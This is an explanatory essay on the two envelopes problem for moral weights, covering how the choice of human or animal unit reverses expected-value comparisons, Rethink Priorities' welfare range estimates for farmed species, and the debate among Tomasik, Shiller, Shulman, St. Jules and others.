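# The two envelopes problem for moral weights across species and minds

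## Why does the choice of unit reverse the answer?

The two envelopes problem for moral weights arises when someone is unsure how much an animal or an artificial mind counts compared with a human, and averages over the possibilities. The result depends on whose welfare is the unit of measurement. Averaging tends to favour the animal when the unit is human welfare and the human when it is animal welfare, even though the probabilities are the same. The best-known statement of the problem is by Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering. Most of the debate since then has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Some organisations in the movement use numerical weights to compare help for people with help for farmed animals.

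A being's moral weight is how much its interests count relative to those of another being, usually a human. One way to estimate it uses the welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst welfare a being can have at a time. If a chicken's range were a tenth of a human's, raising a chicken from the bottom of its range to the top would add a tenth as much welfare as doing the same for a human. Nobody knows the true figure, so people who want to act on one usually use expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that has a 10% chance of paying $50 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $5.

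Averaging moral weights can give different answers depending on which species is the unit. In an example from Tomasik's essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, someone gives even odds to two views, one on which a chicken matters two thirds as much as a human and one on which it matters a tenth as much. With the human as the unit, a chicken seems to be worth about 0.38 of a human on average. With the chicken as the unit, a human is worth 1.5 chickens on the first view and 10 on the second. These average to 5.75, which makes a chicken worth only about 0.17 of a human. The second figure is less than half the first, although the person's beliefs are the same in both calculations.

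### The envelopes

The name comes from a puzzle about money. Someone puts a sum in one envelope and twice that sum in another, and a player picks one without knowing which is which. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument for swapping with a player who finds $100. The other envelope holds either $200 or $50, apparently with equal chances, so on average it holds $125. The same reasoning works for any amount, so the player could conclude that the other envelope is better before opening either one. After swapping, the player could use the same argument to justify swapping back.

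The argument for swapping fails once the two amounts are fixed. Suppose one envelope holds $10 and the other $20. A player gains $10 by swapping if they hold the $10 and loses $10 if they hold the $20, so the average gain is zero. Each envelope has an expected value of $15. The error is in the phrase "the amount in my envelope", which refers to $10 in one case and $20 in the other. The other envelope holds twice that amount only when the amount is $10, and half of it only when it is $20. Averaging "twice" and "half" to get 1.25 therefore combines multiples of two different sums, which is like adding two dollars to half a pound sterling and getting 2.5.

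*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans 2025) makes this diagnosis precise. If the envelopes contain amounts A and B, the expected value of the ratio B/A is correctly calculated as 1.25. The mistake is to use that number to decide whether to switch. The decision depends on how the expected value of B compares with the expected value of A, and the two are equal.

Ackermans proves a sufficient condition for safely reasoning in ratios, even when the unit varies. Roughly, the unit must have the same expected value in each case that the calculation separates. The total in both envelopes meets this condition because it is $30 in either case, but the amount in the player's envelope does not, because it is $10 in one case and $20 in the other. Measured as a share of the total, each envelope holds one third or two thirds with equal probability. Both envelopes therefore have an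 expected share of one half, and the apparent reason to swap disappears.

The same verdict holds with a wider spread of possible sums. If the sums have an upper limit, a player holding a very large amount is probably holding the larger of the two, and the big losses from swapping then cancel the smaller gains elsewhere. Chalmers proves that the average gain from swapping is zero whenever the expected amount is finite. Philosophers still argue about versions in which the expected amount is infinite, but Clark and Shackel (2003) reported in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure* that everybody agrees on the finite cases.

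The moral problem can arise from two theories and some small numbers, without any infinities, but the solution to the finite envelope problem only partly applies to it. In the envelope problem, the player can always go back to dollars, a unit that exists independently of either envelope. It is much less clear that moral value has a comparable unit.

### One human or two elephants

The moral version of the problem predates its name. In *Sentience and brain size*, a thread on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, Tomasik (2009) argued that uncertainty about how intensely insects suffer raises the expected weight of their suffering. Suppose insect suffering is most likely a thousandth as intense as human suffering. If there is also a 20% chance that insects suffer at least half as much as humans, the expected ratio is at least 0.1, a hundred times the most likely figure.

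Tomasik had proposed to set the human level of intensity at 1. A chicken then scores 1 if consciousness is all-or-nothing, and perhaps 0.1 if it comes in degrees. In July of that year another member of the forum, DanielLC, set the insect level at 1 instead. The chicken still scores 1 if consciousness is all-or-nothing, but now it scores 10 if consciousness comes in degrees. So more is at stake if consciousness is all-or-nothing when the unit is human, and if it comes in degrees when the unit is an insect. Tomasik first replied that one could pick either unit. DanielLC asked how to decide which, and Tomasik conceded: "That is a problem -- you're right!" The researcher Carl Shulman made the comparison with envelopes in 2013, and Tomasik posted the example that made the problem famous that August.

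In that example, two elephants and one human are about to suffer temporary pain, and a bystander can spare either the human or both elephants. The bystander is torn between equal counting, on which every individual's pain matters equally, and neuron counting, on which pain matters in proportion to the number of neurons in the brain. Tomasik gives an elephant 23 billion neurons and a human 85 billion, and rounds the ratio to a quarter.

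The elephant figure is wrong, as Tomasik points out in a note on Reducing Suffering. It came from an old version of a Wikipedia list. A better estimate, from Suzana Herculano-Houzel, is 257 billion neurons, 98% of them in the cerebellum. On that raw count, an elephant would count for more than three humans, both theories would favour the elephants, and there would be no puzzle. If cerebellar neurons count for less, the effective number is much lower. The example depends only on the ratio of one quarter, which the reader can treat as a stipulation.

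At even odds between the theories, the calculation runs as follows.

| | Equal counting | Neuron counting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elephants, in units of one human | 2 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| One human, in units of two elephants | 1/2 | 2 | 1.25 |

Whichever side is used as the unit comes out worth less. On the first line, the two elephants are worth 1.25 humans, so the bystander should help the elephants. On the second, the human is worth 1.25 times as much as the pair of elephants, so the bystander should help the human.

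The two lines of the table give different answers because they make different assumptions about how the two theories compare with each other. A reader called localdeity put prices on the outcomes in a comment on *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, a 2024 post by Michael St. Jules. The first line assumes that sparing the human is worth $100 on both theories. Sparing the elephants is then worth $200 on equal counting and $50 on neuron counting, an average of $125, so the elephants win. The second line assumes that sparing the elephants is worth $100 on both theories. Sparing the human is then worth $50 on equal counting and $200 on neuron counting, an average of $125, so the human wins. Each theory ranks the human and the elephants the same way in both lines, but the human's value is equal on both theories in the first line and four times as high on neuron counting in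 the second. The person doing the sum may not notice that they have made either assumption.

### The mathematics of the reversal

The answer reverses because the average of a ratio is generally not the inverse of the average of the inverted ratio. Let H be the value of helping the human and C the value of helping the animals. As St. Jules's post notes, for positive values the expected value of C/H multiplied by the expected value of H/C exceeds 1 unless the ratio is constant. For the elephants, the product is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, whereas consistent exchange rates would give exactly 1.

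The excess arises because ratios are lopsided. Twice as much and half as much are mirror images, yet 2 lies a whole unit above 1 and 1/2 lies only half a unit below it. A ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, so averaging ratios flatters whatever stands on top of the fraction. The wider the uncertainty, the worse this gets. Give even odds to a chicken being worth a hundredth of a human and to its being worth a millionth. In human units, a chicken is worth about 1/200 of a human. In chicken units, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens. (The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky met a pair of calculations like this in 2018 when weighing chickens against people.)

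The remedy, as with the money, is to average the values first and take the ratio afterwards. Suppose for the moment that all the theories' values can sit on one scale. Write pᵢ for the probability of theory i, and Hᵢ and Cᵢ for the value of helping the human and the animals if theory i is true. Then

E(H) = Σ pᵢHᵢ

E(C) = Σ pᵢCᵢ = Σ pᵢHᵢ(Cᵢ/Hᵢ)

and dividing the second by the first gives

**E(C)/E(H) = Σ pᵢHᵢ(Cᵢ/Hᵢ) / Σ pᵢHᵢ**

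This is still an average of the ratios Cᵢ/Hᵢ, but each ratio is weighted by pᵢHᵢ rather than pᵢ alone. A theory on which helping the human matters more in absolute terms therefore has more influence on the result. A table of moral weights supplies the ratios and a person's credences supply the probabilities, but neither supplies the Hᵢ. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related practical recommendation to write out the full table of values under each credible theory, not just the cases with a large upside.

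Each of the simple calculations assumes that one value is the same on every theory. Using a human unit assumes that Hᵢ is the same, so it cancels and the formula becomes Σ pᵢ(Cᵢ/Hᵢ), the average number of humans the animals are worth. Using an animal unit assumes that Cᵢ is the same, so the formula becomes 1 / Σ pᵢ(Hᵢ/Cᵢ), the inverse of the average number of animals a human is worth. Both assumptions can be true only if the theories agree about the ratio, in which case no averaging is needed.

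In the elephant case, the ratios leave out only one number, k, which is the value of sparing the human on neuron counting divided by its value on equal counting. If the two methods are equally likely to be right, the formula reduces to (2 + k/2) / (1 + k).

| k | What it assumes | Value of two elephants, in humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human's value is the same on both theories | 1.25 |
| 2 | The total at stake is the same on both theories | 1.00 |
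| 4 | The elephants' value is the same on both theories | 0.80 |

Let k be how many times more a human is worth under neuron counting than under equal counting. The choice is a tie if k is 2. A lower k favors the elephants and a higher k favors the human. A bystander with no opinion about k has no grounds for either answer, even if they have estimated everything else carefully.

The well-known "zero-one rule" also produces a tie. It sets the worst available outcome at 0 and the best at 1 on each theory. Here the worst outcome is that all three are hurt and the best is that none is. Sparing the elephants covers two thirds of the distance on equal counting and one third on neuron counting, while sparing the human covers one third and two thirds respectively, so both options average one half. This is like measuring each envelope as a share of their joint total, except that the total really was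 the same in both cases with the money, while here the rule stipulates that it is. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik declines to adopt the rule generally, partly because it seems to favour selfishness. Someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters, or that of every animal on Earth, would find it far easier to raise their own welfare by a given fraction of its maximum than to raise all animals' welfare by the same fraction.

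### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

Sometimes k has a true value that research could find. Tomasik's central claim is that this is so when we are uncertain about facts, but not when we are uncertain about morality. He states this claim using utility functions, which assign higher numbers to better outcomes.

Suppose a single function measures pleasure by the number of neurons firing per second in certain precisely specified "hedonic hotspots" of the brain, and the choice is between creating one happy human and two happy elephants for one minute. Scientists have measured the human, who scores 1. They have studied elephants less, and think the pair is equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so they are the better choice. Swapping from the human to the elephants gains 0.25 on average, and swapping back loses 0.25. The argument for the human would treat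 the elephants' score as known and the human's as uncertain, which contradicts what the scientists know. If they had measured the elephants and not the human, the human would rightly have been the better bet, because the evidence would have been different.

Suppose two utility functions are equally likely to be right. The first, f₁, weights beings by neurons and gives the human 1 and the two elephants 1/2 in total. The second, f₂, counts individuals equally and gives the human 1 and the elephants 2. The elephants then average 1.25 and the human 1. But multiplying every number in a utility function by the same positive factor doesn't change its recommendations, so 1,000 × f₁ expresses the same moral view as f₁. If it replaces f₁, the human averages 500.5 and the elephants 251. If f₂ is multiplied by a large number instead, the elephants' average is nearly twice the human's. Neither view contains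 anything that singles out the right factor, and Reducing Suffering therefore considers the moral version of the problem insoluble. Tomasik identifies it with an old difficulty in economics, how to compare one person's gain with another's loss when we know only what each of them prefers.

The same problem can arise within a single life. Another of Tomasik's examples is Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood and dies at 23 after some months of cancer. Two utilitarians agree on the facts of Jim's life but weigh them differently. A traditional utilitarian judges that Jim had ten times as much happiness as suffering, and writes +10 and −1. A weak negative utilitarian, who gives suffering extra weight, judges that the suffering was ten times as great as the happiness. If the second judgement is written as +10 and −100, and the two views are equally likely, the expected value of Jim's life is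 −40.5, so it was bad on the whole. If the second judgement is written as +0.1 and −1, which is the same ratio, the expected value is +4.05 and the life was good.

Tomasik therefore accepts expected values when the uncertainty is about how animals' brains work, but he warns against averaging moral weights when the uncertainty is about how much to care. In that case, he would rather let the competing views bargain over resources, as factions do in a parliament.

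Arithmetic can't settle which sort of uncertainty the elephants involve. If the number of neurons is evidence about how much an elephant's pain hurts, there is a fact to be uncertain about, and the case resembles the unmeasured pleasure. But if two people could agree on everything that happens in an elephant's brain and still differ on how far to count it, no measurement will supply k. Tomasik takes the second view, and wrote in the 2010 forum thread that how much pain an organism feels "has no objective answer" and depends on how much we want to care about it. Defenders of a human unit start from the first view and add that people know their own pain directly, whichever theory of brains turns out to be true. Tomasik tried a version of that argument in 2013, suggesting that a human has in effect already looked inside the human envelope. Another forum member, utilitymonster, replied that an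 insect could have said the same about its own envelope.

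## Can human experience serve as the fixed unit?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, has estimated the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species, always using the human as the unit. If that choice is only a convention, the estimates are hard to act on, because another convention would have given different results. Defenders of the estimates think the choice is more than a convention, because people know what their own pain is like before they have any theory of brains, and they want to find out how much of the same thing a chicken experiences.

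### How the Moral Weight Project makes its estimates

The Moral Weight Project ran from May 2021 to October 2022. Bob Fischer presented its figures in *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (2023). The team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. It also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A chicken's welfare range then depends only on how intense its best and worst experiences can be.

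Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the team used proxies, observable traits that provide evidence of it. Pleasure and pain presumably evolved because they were useful, perhaps by helping animals learn or rank their options. The team searched the literature for more than 90 traits connected with such functions, including responses to painkillers, mourning, and the ability to unlearn a habit that no longer brings a reward.

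The *Moral Weight Explainer*, a plain-language guide to the method, describes the next steps. Researchers gave each species a range of probabilities for each trait, such as 50% to 75% for "lean yes". Where they found no research, they entered zero, which lowers the figures for little-studied animals. They then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation thousands of times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random. Nine equally weighted models turned the inputs into welfare ranges. One simply counts traits. Another cubes the score, so an animal with half the traits gets an eighth instead of a half. A third model uses the number of neurons instead of behaviour. The researchers stipulated that humans have every trait and set the human range at 1.

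The team also adjusted for the chance that a species feels nothing and for the speed of its experience. Their rough proxy for speed was the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Some animals score higher than humans on that measure, which is one reason a few of the upper figures exceed 1.

| Welfare range (human = 1) | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
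| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

In August 2026 Rethink Priorities still had these figures on its website. A later book by Fischer gives shrimp a higher estimate, 8% of the human range. The intervals are very wide, and a single model can determine one end. Without the neuron-count model, the pig's 5th percentile would be 0.20 instead of 0.005.

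The chicken's 0.332 compares the intensity of chicken and human experiences at a moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Anyone using the figure still has to estimate how much an intervention changes an animal's life. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with a chicken whose range is a tenth of a human's. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50, the chicken's runs from −5 to 5. Suppose a caged hen is half as badly off as she could be, at −2.5, and a cage-free system would bring her to −1.25. The gain of 1.25 is 2.5% of the distance from neutral to the top of the human scale, so a year of it is worth 0.025 years of healthy human life. If the chicken's range were ten times smaller, the reform would be worth a tenth as much.

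### Why Shiller thinks the method escapes the problem

In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024), Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, answers the charge that the envelope problem undermines these numbers. He finds three separate difficulties in the problem.

The "pinning problem" arises when we name an unknown amount and then use it as a unit, as the player does with "the amount in my envelope". A moral weight goes wrong in the same way if its unit is worth more under some hypotheses than under others. Such a unit is not always a mistake. Shiller imagines Spencer, who cares only about the ratio of his winnings to Trish's, and would rather have $2 to her $1 than $500 to her $1,000. Spencer should therefore take whichever envelope Trish leaves.

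The "ratio incorporation problem" is about how to use a ratio once we have it. Suppose an oracle tells a donor that a tuberculosis charity does either ten times as much good as a lead-removal charity or half as much, at even odds. Which charity has the higher expected value depends on which estimate the donor holds fixed, even though the ratios sound like a reason to fund tuberculosis work. If the donor is sure that the tuberculosis charity does 10 units of good, the lead charity does either 1 or 20, an average of 10.5, which is slightly more. If the donor is sure that the lead charity does 1 unit, the tuberculosis charity does either 10 or 0.5, an average of 5.25, which is much more. The oracle's ratios don't determine which of the two estimates to revise.

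Shiller's "metric locality problem" is that two theories may measure value on scales that cannot be translated into each other, just as degrees Fahrenheit cannot be converted into euros. Translating between two scales requires two points of contact. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit agree at −40, and the interval from 0 to 100 in Celsius matches the interval from 32 to 212 in Fahrenheit. For welfare, Shiller takes zero, the value of not existing as a subject of welfare, to mean the same thing on every scale, and human welfare provides the second point.

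There are two reasons to treat human welfare as the same on every theory. First, the project uses a single moral theory, hedonism, throughout. Its models disagree about whether brain size or behaviour is better evidence of how an animal feels, which is a factual question. One model, which distinguishes higher from lower pleasures, does have a moral rationale, but Shiller reports that dropping it would change little. Second, we know from introspection how bad a pricked finger feels, however neurons relate to suffering. Learning the true ratio between human and chicken pain should not make a person's migraine feel any better or worse. So in the elephant case the human's value stays fixed while the elephants' value varies, and the bystander should spare the elephants.

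The project's unit is a welfare range rather than a single experience like a pricked finger. A welfare range runs from the worst experience to the best, and few people have felt either. Shiller acknowledges the assumption that we have access to the range of our own capacity for suffering, and calls such access "somewhat mysterious". But to address the envelope problem, we need only some human experience whose value is the same under every model. A migraine will do if its value relative to the rest of human experience doesn't vary between models.

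### Human pain as the thing to be explained

St. Jules was sceptical of such comparisons until late 2023 but then reached a similar view, and he credits Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea. He addresses a harder case, in which the theories disagree about what consciousness is. For instance, one theory identifies it with integrated information and another with the broadcasting of information across the brain. Neither theory provides a way to compare an amount of experience on one with an amount on the other. But both are meant to explain the experiences that humans report, so St. Jules proposes using those experiences to compare them.

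He likens this to finding out that ice is water. Someone who learned this would conclude that the world contains more water than they had thought, but they would have no reason to revise their estimate of how much water is in a lake. If they valued water for its own sake, the discovery would be good news. Similarly, if we learned that chickens are conscious, we would learn that there is more of something we already care about, and our own pain would matter as much as before. People also wouldn't care less about a headache after hearing that the human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion.

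The argument also gives a reason not to use the chicken as the unit. If there is any chance that chickens feel nothing, their welfare might be worth zero. Calculating the expected number of chickens that a human is worth then requires dividing by zero, so the result is infinite or undefined. St. Jules adds that we understand chicken suffering only by comparison with our own. He does not think a single human unit covers everything, because people can also be unsure how their own pleasures, pains and preferences compare.

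### Did the unit settle the results in advance?

Carl Shulman thought so. In a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected that the project had built its conclusions into its method. He gave the example of an elephant and a fruit fly. Rewarding or hurting an elephant may adjust millions of times as many neural computations as doing the same to a fly, and perhaps moral weight scales with that number.

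Suppose the scaling hypothesis, on which an elephant counts a million times as much as a fly, has a 1% chance of being true, and there is a 99% chance that the two count equally. If the fly is the unit, the elephant is worth about 10,000 flies. If the elephant is the unit, the fly is worth 0.99 elephants. With the elephant as the unit, even someone 99% confident in the scaling hypothesis would value the fly at a hundredth of an elephant, so a few hundred flies would outweigh the elephant. Shulman noted that the same reasoning could favour thermostats over insects, and then electrons over thermostats.

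The effect on the project's own species is smaller but still large. In a comment on Shiller's post, Vasco Grilo gives a one-in-twelve chance to weighting by neurons, which makes a human worth 389 chickens, and otherwise values a human at about three chickens. A chicken is then worth 0.305 humans with the human as the unit, and 0.028 with the chicken as the unit. Grilo suggested a geometric mean, which gives about 0.22 either way. Shiller replied that no formula based on the ratios alone can be right, because the answer depends on which side of each ratio changes. The headline figures are medians, which give the same comparison in either unit, but this doesn't help much because maximising expected value requires means, which depend on the unit.

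Fischer's team replied that a larger brain might make feelings duller or stronger. An intelligent animal can work out that fire is dangerous, so it may need less pain to keep it away. If such hypotheses are included, elephants and flies might differ by a few orders of magnitude, but perhaps not by five or six. The team also wanted to avoid a method that lets whichever improbable hypothesis posits the largest gap dominate the result. St. Jules disputed the scaling hypothesis itself. He argued that the brain's learning adjustments happen unconsciously and that blocking them would not change how a pain feels at the time, so he put the chance that they matter in themselves below 0.1%.

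Shulman is right about the arithmetic. With the human fixed at 1, a model that favours humans can at worst contribute nothing to the chicken's average, while in chicken units it can raise the human's average without limit. "Predetermined" is still too strong, since the traits do separate pigs from silkworms. And the human unit is a bias only if human welfare really is greater on the models that favour humans. On Grilo's numbers, holding the chicken constant would mean that a person's migraine is about 130 times worse if neuron counting is true than if it is false. That is hard to believe of a feeling. It is easier to believe of moral importance, if importance can depend on something besides how a state feels. (Shulman's doubts do not make him an opponent of spending on animals. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, a post that argues for animal welfare over global health, quotes him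 as "a fan" of more animal welfare work, because so few people fund it.)

### The alien's calculation

If introspection justifies a human unit for humans, it should justify an alien unit for aliens. A commenter called titotal made this point to Shiller with a story about two spaceships. A human and an alien each have a companion adrift in space, and there is time to save only one. Suppose welfare is proportional to the number of neurons. The human gives a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many, and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. The human therefore values the alien at 3.025 humans on average. The alien reasons the same way and values the human at 3.025 aliens. Each would save the other's companion, even if their own were slightly easier to reach. According to titotal, the situation is symmetrical and both are wrong.

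Shiller answered that the two have different evidence, since each knows only one kind of experience from the inside, so their disagreement is not so strange. He also saw a problem with treating the two lives as equal. Most people would pay $1 for a bet that returns $0.10, $1 or $10 with those same probabilities. It is awkward to explain why the bet stops being attractive when the returns depend on the alien's neurons and the stakes are lives instead of dollars.

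Lukas Finnveden used the symmetry to construct a case in which someone predictably loses money. Suppose a person has forgotten what every experience is like, and thinks an alien's welfare might be worth half as much as a human's, the same or twice as much. With no evidence either way, they should be indifferent between helping the human and helping the alien, so they would accept a penny to choose the human. Then they remember what their experiences are like. Whatever they remember, they take their own experiences as the unit, conclude that the alien's welfare is worth more on average, and pay two pennies to help the alien instead, so they were certain from the start to lose a penny overall.

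Shiller replies that no sensible set of starting beliefs produces this loss. Suppose that human and alien welfare can each be only 1 or 2, and that they differ. Someone who discovers that the human's is 2 also learns that the alien's is 1, and should help the human. The alien looks better whatever the person discovers only if, at every level of human welfare, the alien's is equally likely to be half or double that level. If human welfare has a maximum, alien welfare must then be able to reach twice that, so the person had reason to favour the alien all along. If it has no maximum, the person must give zero probability to every particular level, which causes predictable losses for unrelated reasons. This resembles the standard treatment of the money envelopes, in which a very large sum is probably the larger of the two.

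St. Jules preferred to deny that anyone is in the forgetful person's position, because people learned what suffering is by suffering and never had to choose a unit beforehand. He thought an AI might be in that position and could use a method that needs no common unit.

Finnveden accepted that prior beliefs and a proper update would remove the paradox, but said he had never seen anyone carry out the update. It would mean estimating how intense conscious experience was likely to be, then asking whether one's own was better or worse than expected. A person who was pleasantly surprised should raise the value of humans relative to animals. Finnveden suspected that nobody does this because the question makes no sense. If introspection does reveal how large human welfare is, the Moral Weight Project left out a step that could move its results in either direction. If it does not, holding human value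 constant needs another justification, such as St. Jules's claim that human experience is what the theories have in common.

### Does feeling pain show how much of it there is?

Will Howard disputes that claim. He once agreed with St. Jules, but changed his mind because he came to think that theories of welfare predict only relative amounts. He imagines a robot that feels nothing but has worked out the correct theory. It knows that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but it would not be surprised to learn that a stubbed toe is worth −1 on some absolute scale, or −0.001. Howard thinks that every theory is likewise compatible with any absolute amount, so stubbing a toe gives no evidence about how human welfare on one theory compares with human welfare on another. Someone who already had reason to think that humans have five times as much welfare on theory B as on theory A should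 still think so after stubbing a toe.

Two theories of brain size show how such a reason might arise. Both hold that consciousness begins at a certain number of neurons. Above that threshold, welfare grows in proportion to the number of neurons on the linear theory and to its square on the quadratic theory. Suppose welfare at the threshold is 1 on both theories, and a human brain has 1,000 times the threshold number of neurons and an animal's has 10 times. Human welfare is then 1,000 on the linear theory and 1,000,000 on the quadratic theory, while the animal's is 10 and 100, respectively. If the two theories are equally likely, the animal's expected welfare divided by the human's is about 0.00011. If human welfare is instead fixed at 1 on both theories, the animal's expected welfare is about 0.005, some 46 times higher.

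St. Jules accepted the point about the robot but denied that people are in its position. Physicists could compare Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity through the falling objects that both had to explain. In his view, theories of welfare likewise have to fit how the toe feels, and should be scaled to match that feeling.

St. Jules seems to have the stronger argument on the brain-size example. The figure of 0.00011 comes from assuming that a brain exactly at the threshold has the same welfare on both theories, and nobody has felt what it is like to be such a brain. Human experience is a better point at which to equate welfare across the theories. Howard also thought human welfare should be treated as equal across theories in many cases, but only because there is no principled reason to do otherwise, and he said he had not managed to formalise his argument. His stronger example is theories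 on which a brain contains several conscious subsystems, some of which suffer in ways introspection would miss. The human total could then differ between theories while the felt headache stayed the same. St. Jules would estimate the number of these hidden sufferers and add their welfare to the welfare we can feel. This keeps a human unit, but that unit is no longer the value of a whole human.

### Is there a fact about what counts as suffering?

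All these replies assume that the models disagree about facts, which Tomasik and Shulman doubt. According to Shiller, they hold that suffering is partly a moral concept and that the physical facts do not fully determine which states count as suffering. On this view, even if introspection clearly revealed what human suffering is like, it would not help us decide whether a shrimp's states count as suffering.

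Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens, whose brains are more likely to share whatever natural kind of state underlies human consciousness. He suggests that a welfare range could itself be indeterminate where the facts don't settle it. If there are no facts about welfare ranges at all, he says, the problem is with the project's aims, not its way of averaging. That defends the arithmetic but weakens the figures, which people use to decide whom to help. The figures would be weakened most for the simplest animals, where the method is already questionable. Shiller warns against trusting the results for very distant species and would not extend the method directly to non-biological systems. According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer does not think the method applies even to silkworms, which are in the published table.

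Shiller does not think that moral disagreement always rules out a common unit. If something has value for the same reasons on two theories, he would treat its value as equal on both. In one of his examples, an animal programme is worth 500 units and a health programme 1 on a hedonist view. On a broader view, pain matters in exactly the same way but human flourishing matters too, and the programmes are worth 500 and 1,000. If the two views are equally likely, the health programme has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 500, and the comparison is legitimate because a unit of pain is worth the same on both views. It is doubtful that the elephant case meets Shiller's condition when the dispute is moral, since the human's pain has value for different reasons on the two theories. On equal counting it matters because it belongs to an individual, and on neuron counting it matters because of how many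 neurons are involved.

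## What can be done if no single unit can be fixed?

The envelope problem can arise within a single human life. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules compares a pain with a preference that rests on a judgement about what is good, such as wanting one's work to last after one's death. Suppose the pain is equally likely to matter twice as much as the preference or half as much. Whichever is used as the unit, the other is worth 1.25 units on average. The person can't tell by introspection which to hold fixed, because they know both at first hand and are still unsure how they compare. St. Jules has the same trouble comparing his own pains, and doubts that there is a precise fact about how much worse one was than another.

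A commenter on the post took this further, arguing that some people may feel things more intensely than others and that nobody knows whether their own experience is above or below average. Anyone who takes their own experience as the unit should then conclude that other people matter more than they do themselves. A society of altruists who all reasoned this way would make mistakes. Memory causes a similar problem, because someone who is not in pain now has to rely on a recollection that may understate how bad past pain was. St. Jules largely agreed and proposes using several units.

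He would pick a reference point, such as a particular burn, hold its value constant, and measure everything else against it, including human preferences and the suffering of chickens. He would then repeat this with other reference points. If the ratio between two reference points is known, the results can go into one weighted sum. If it isn't, the final decision needs a method that works without a common unit.

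This doesn't produce a single moral weight, but it may produce a lower limit. Let H be the value at stake for a human and C the value at stake for a chicken, both measured against the same reference point. Suppose that, for any value H might reach, C has at least half the probability of reaching a hundredth of it. In symbols, P(C ≥ x/100) ≥ ½ P(H ≥ x) for every positive x. The expected value of a quantity that is never negative is the area under the curve of such probabilities, so

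E(C) = ∫ P(C ≥ y) dy = (1/100) ∫ P(C ≥ x/100) dx ≥ (1/200) ∫ P(H ≥ x) dx = 0.005 E(H)

At a ratio of exactly 0.005, helping 300,000 chickens is worth more than helping 1,000 people, and helping 100,000 chickens is worth less.

The condition is easiest to accept for pain. St. Jules thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a burn or a broken bone hurts a chicken about as much as it hurts a person, which would be enough by itself to meet the condition. The evidence is thinner for preferences. Pigs can learn to press levers in different patterns depending on whether they are anxious, which suggests that they can recognise anxiety, but St. Jules knew of no such study in birds. The condition is harder still to accept for duties and rights. Immanuel Kant thought we owe duties only to rational beings, while the philosophers Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard include other animals. If this disagreement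 is about morality rather than about what chickens are like, the duties Regan recognises might be far weaker than Kant's, or impossible to compare with them. St. Jules leaves that question open, so the limit of 0.005 is much better supported for suffering than for rights.

### Values that two theories share

Shiller's method of equating what two theories value for the same reasons can also measure the value of something that only one of them values. His "hedonism+" values pleasure and pain as hedonism does, but also values personal autonomy. We can measure the value of autonomy in units of pain by how much pain is worth accepting for its sake under hedonism+.

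The philosopher Stefan Riedener, whom St. Jules quotes, has a more general account. Riedener is a constructivist about these comparisons. He thinks they are true because a reasonable person would arrive at them, not because of some independent fact about how theories compare. Reasonable people prefer simple and coherent sets of beliefs, and they don't assume, without an explanation, that they have always badly misjudged their everyday reasons for acting. For someone unsure whether morality is only about benefiting people who exist anyway or also about creating happy people, the simplest assumption is that benefits to existing people matter equally on both views.

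This kind of calibration gives more influence to theories that value more things. In Riedener's example, the view that also values new people has more at stake, so it tends to determine the result. Shiller noticed the same tendency and was not sure it was a mistake. It can also work against animals. Suppose one version of hedonism gives extra weight to complex pleasures, which humans have more of, and both versions agree about simple pains. If a simple pain is the unit, a whole human life has more value at stake on the version that counts complexity. The human total therefore differs between the versions, and the average shifts towards humans.

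The method stops working when theories value the same thing for different reasons, as equal counting and neuron counting seem to do in the elephant case. Riedener's norms might still help. Relieving human pain is one of our most familiar reasons for acting, so a cautious person might hold its value constant and let the elephants' value vary. That would favour the elephants, but only because of a rule for revising beliefs. Someone who thought they had misjudged human pain, and could explain why, would be free to set the scale differently.

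### Giving each theory an equal say

If two theories share no value, we can still stipulate a scale. The zero-one rule, which produced a tie in the elephant case, requires a worst and a best outcome for each theory. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik objects that the best outcome is unclear. The best life for a person might be the best that their present brain allows, or it might involve a rewired brain that is much larger and lasts forever. Some theories have no best outcome because, according to them, adding another happy life always makes the world better.

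The philosopher Ted Lockhart avoided this difficulty by comparing only the options available in a given choice, but the resulting rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose there are three elephants instead of two. Sparing them is worth three humans on equal counting and three quarters of a human on neuron counting, so equal counting strongly favours the elephants and neuron counting mildly favours the human. If the only options are the two rescues, each theory gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, and the result is still a tie. If the scale runs from sparing nobody to sparing everyone, as in Tomasik's version, sparing the elephants scores about 0.59 and sparing the human about 0.41.

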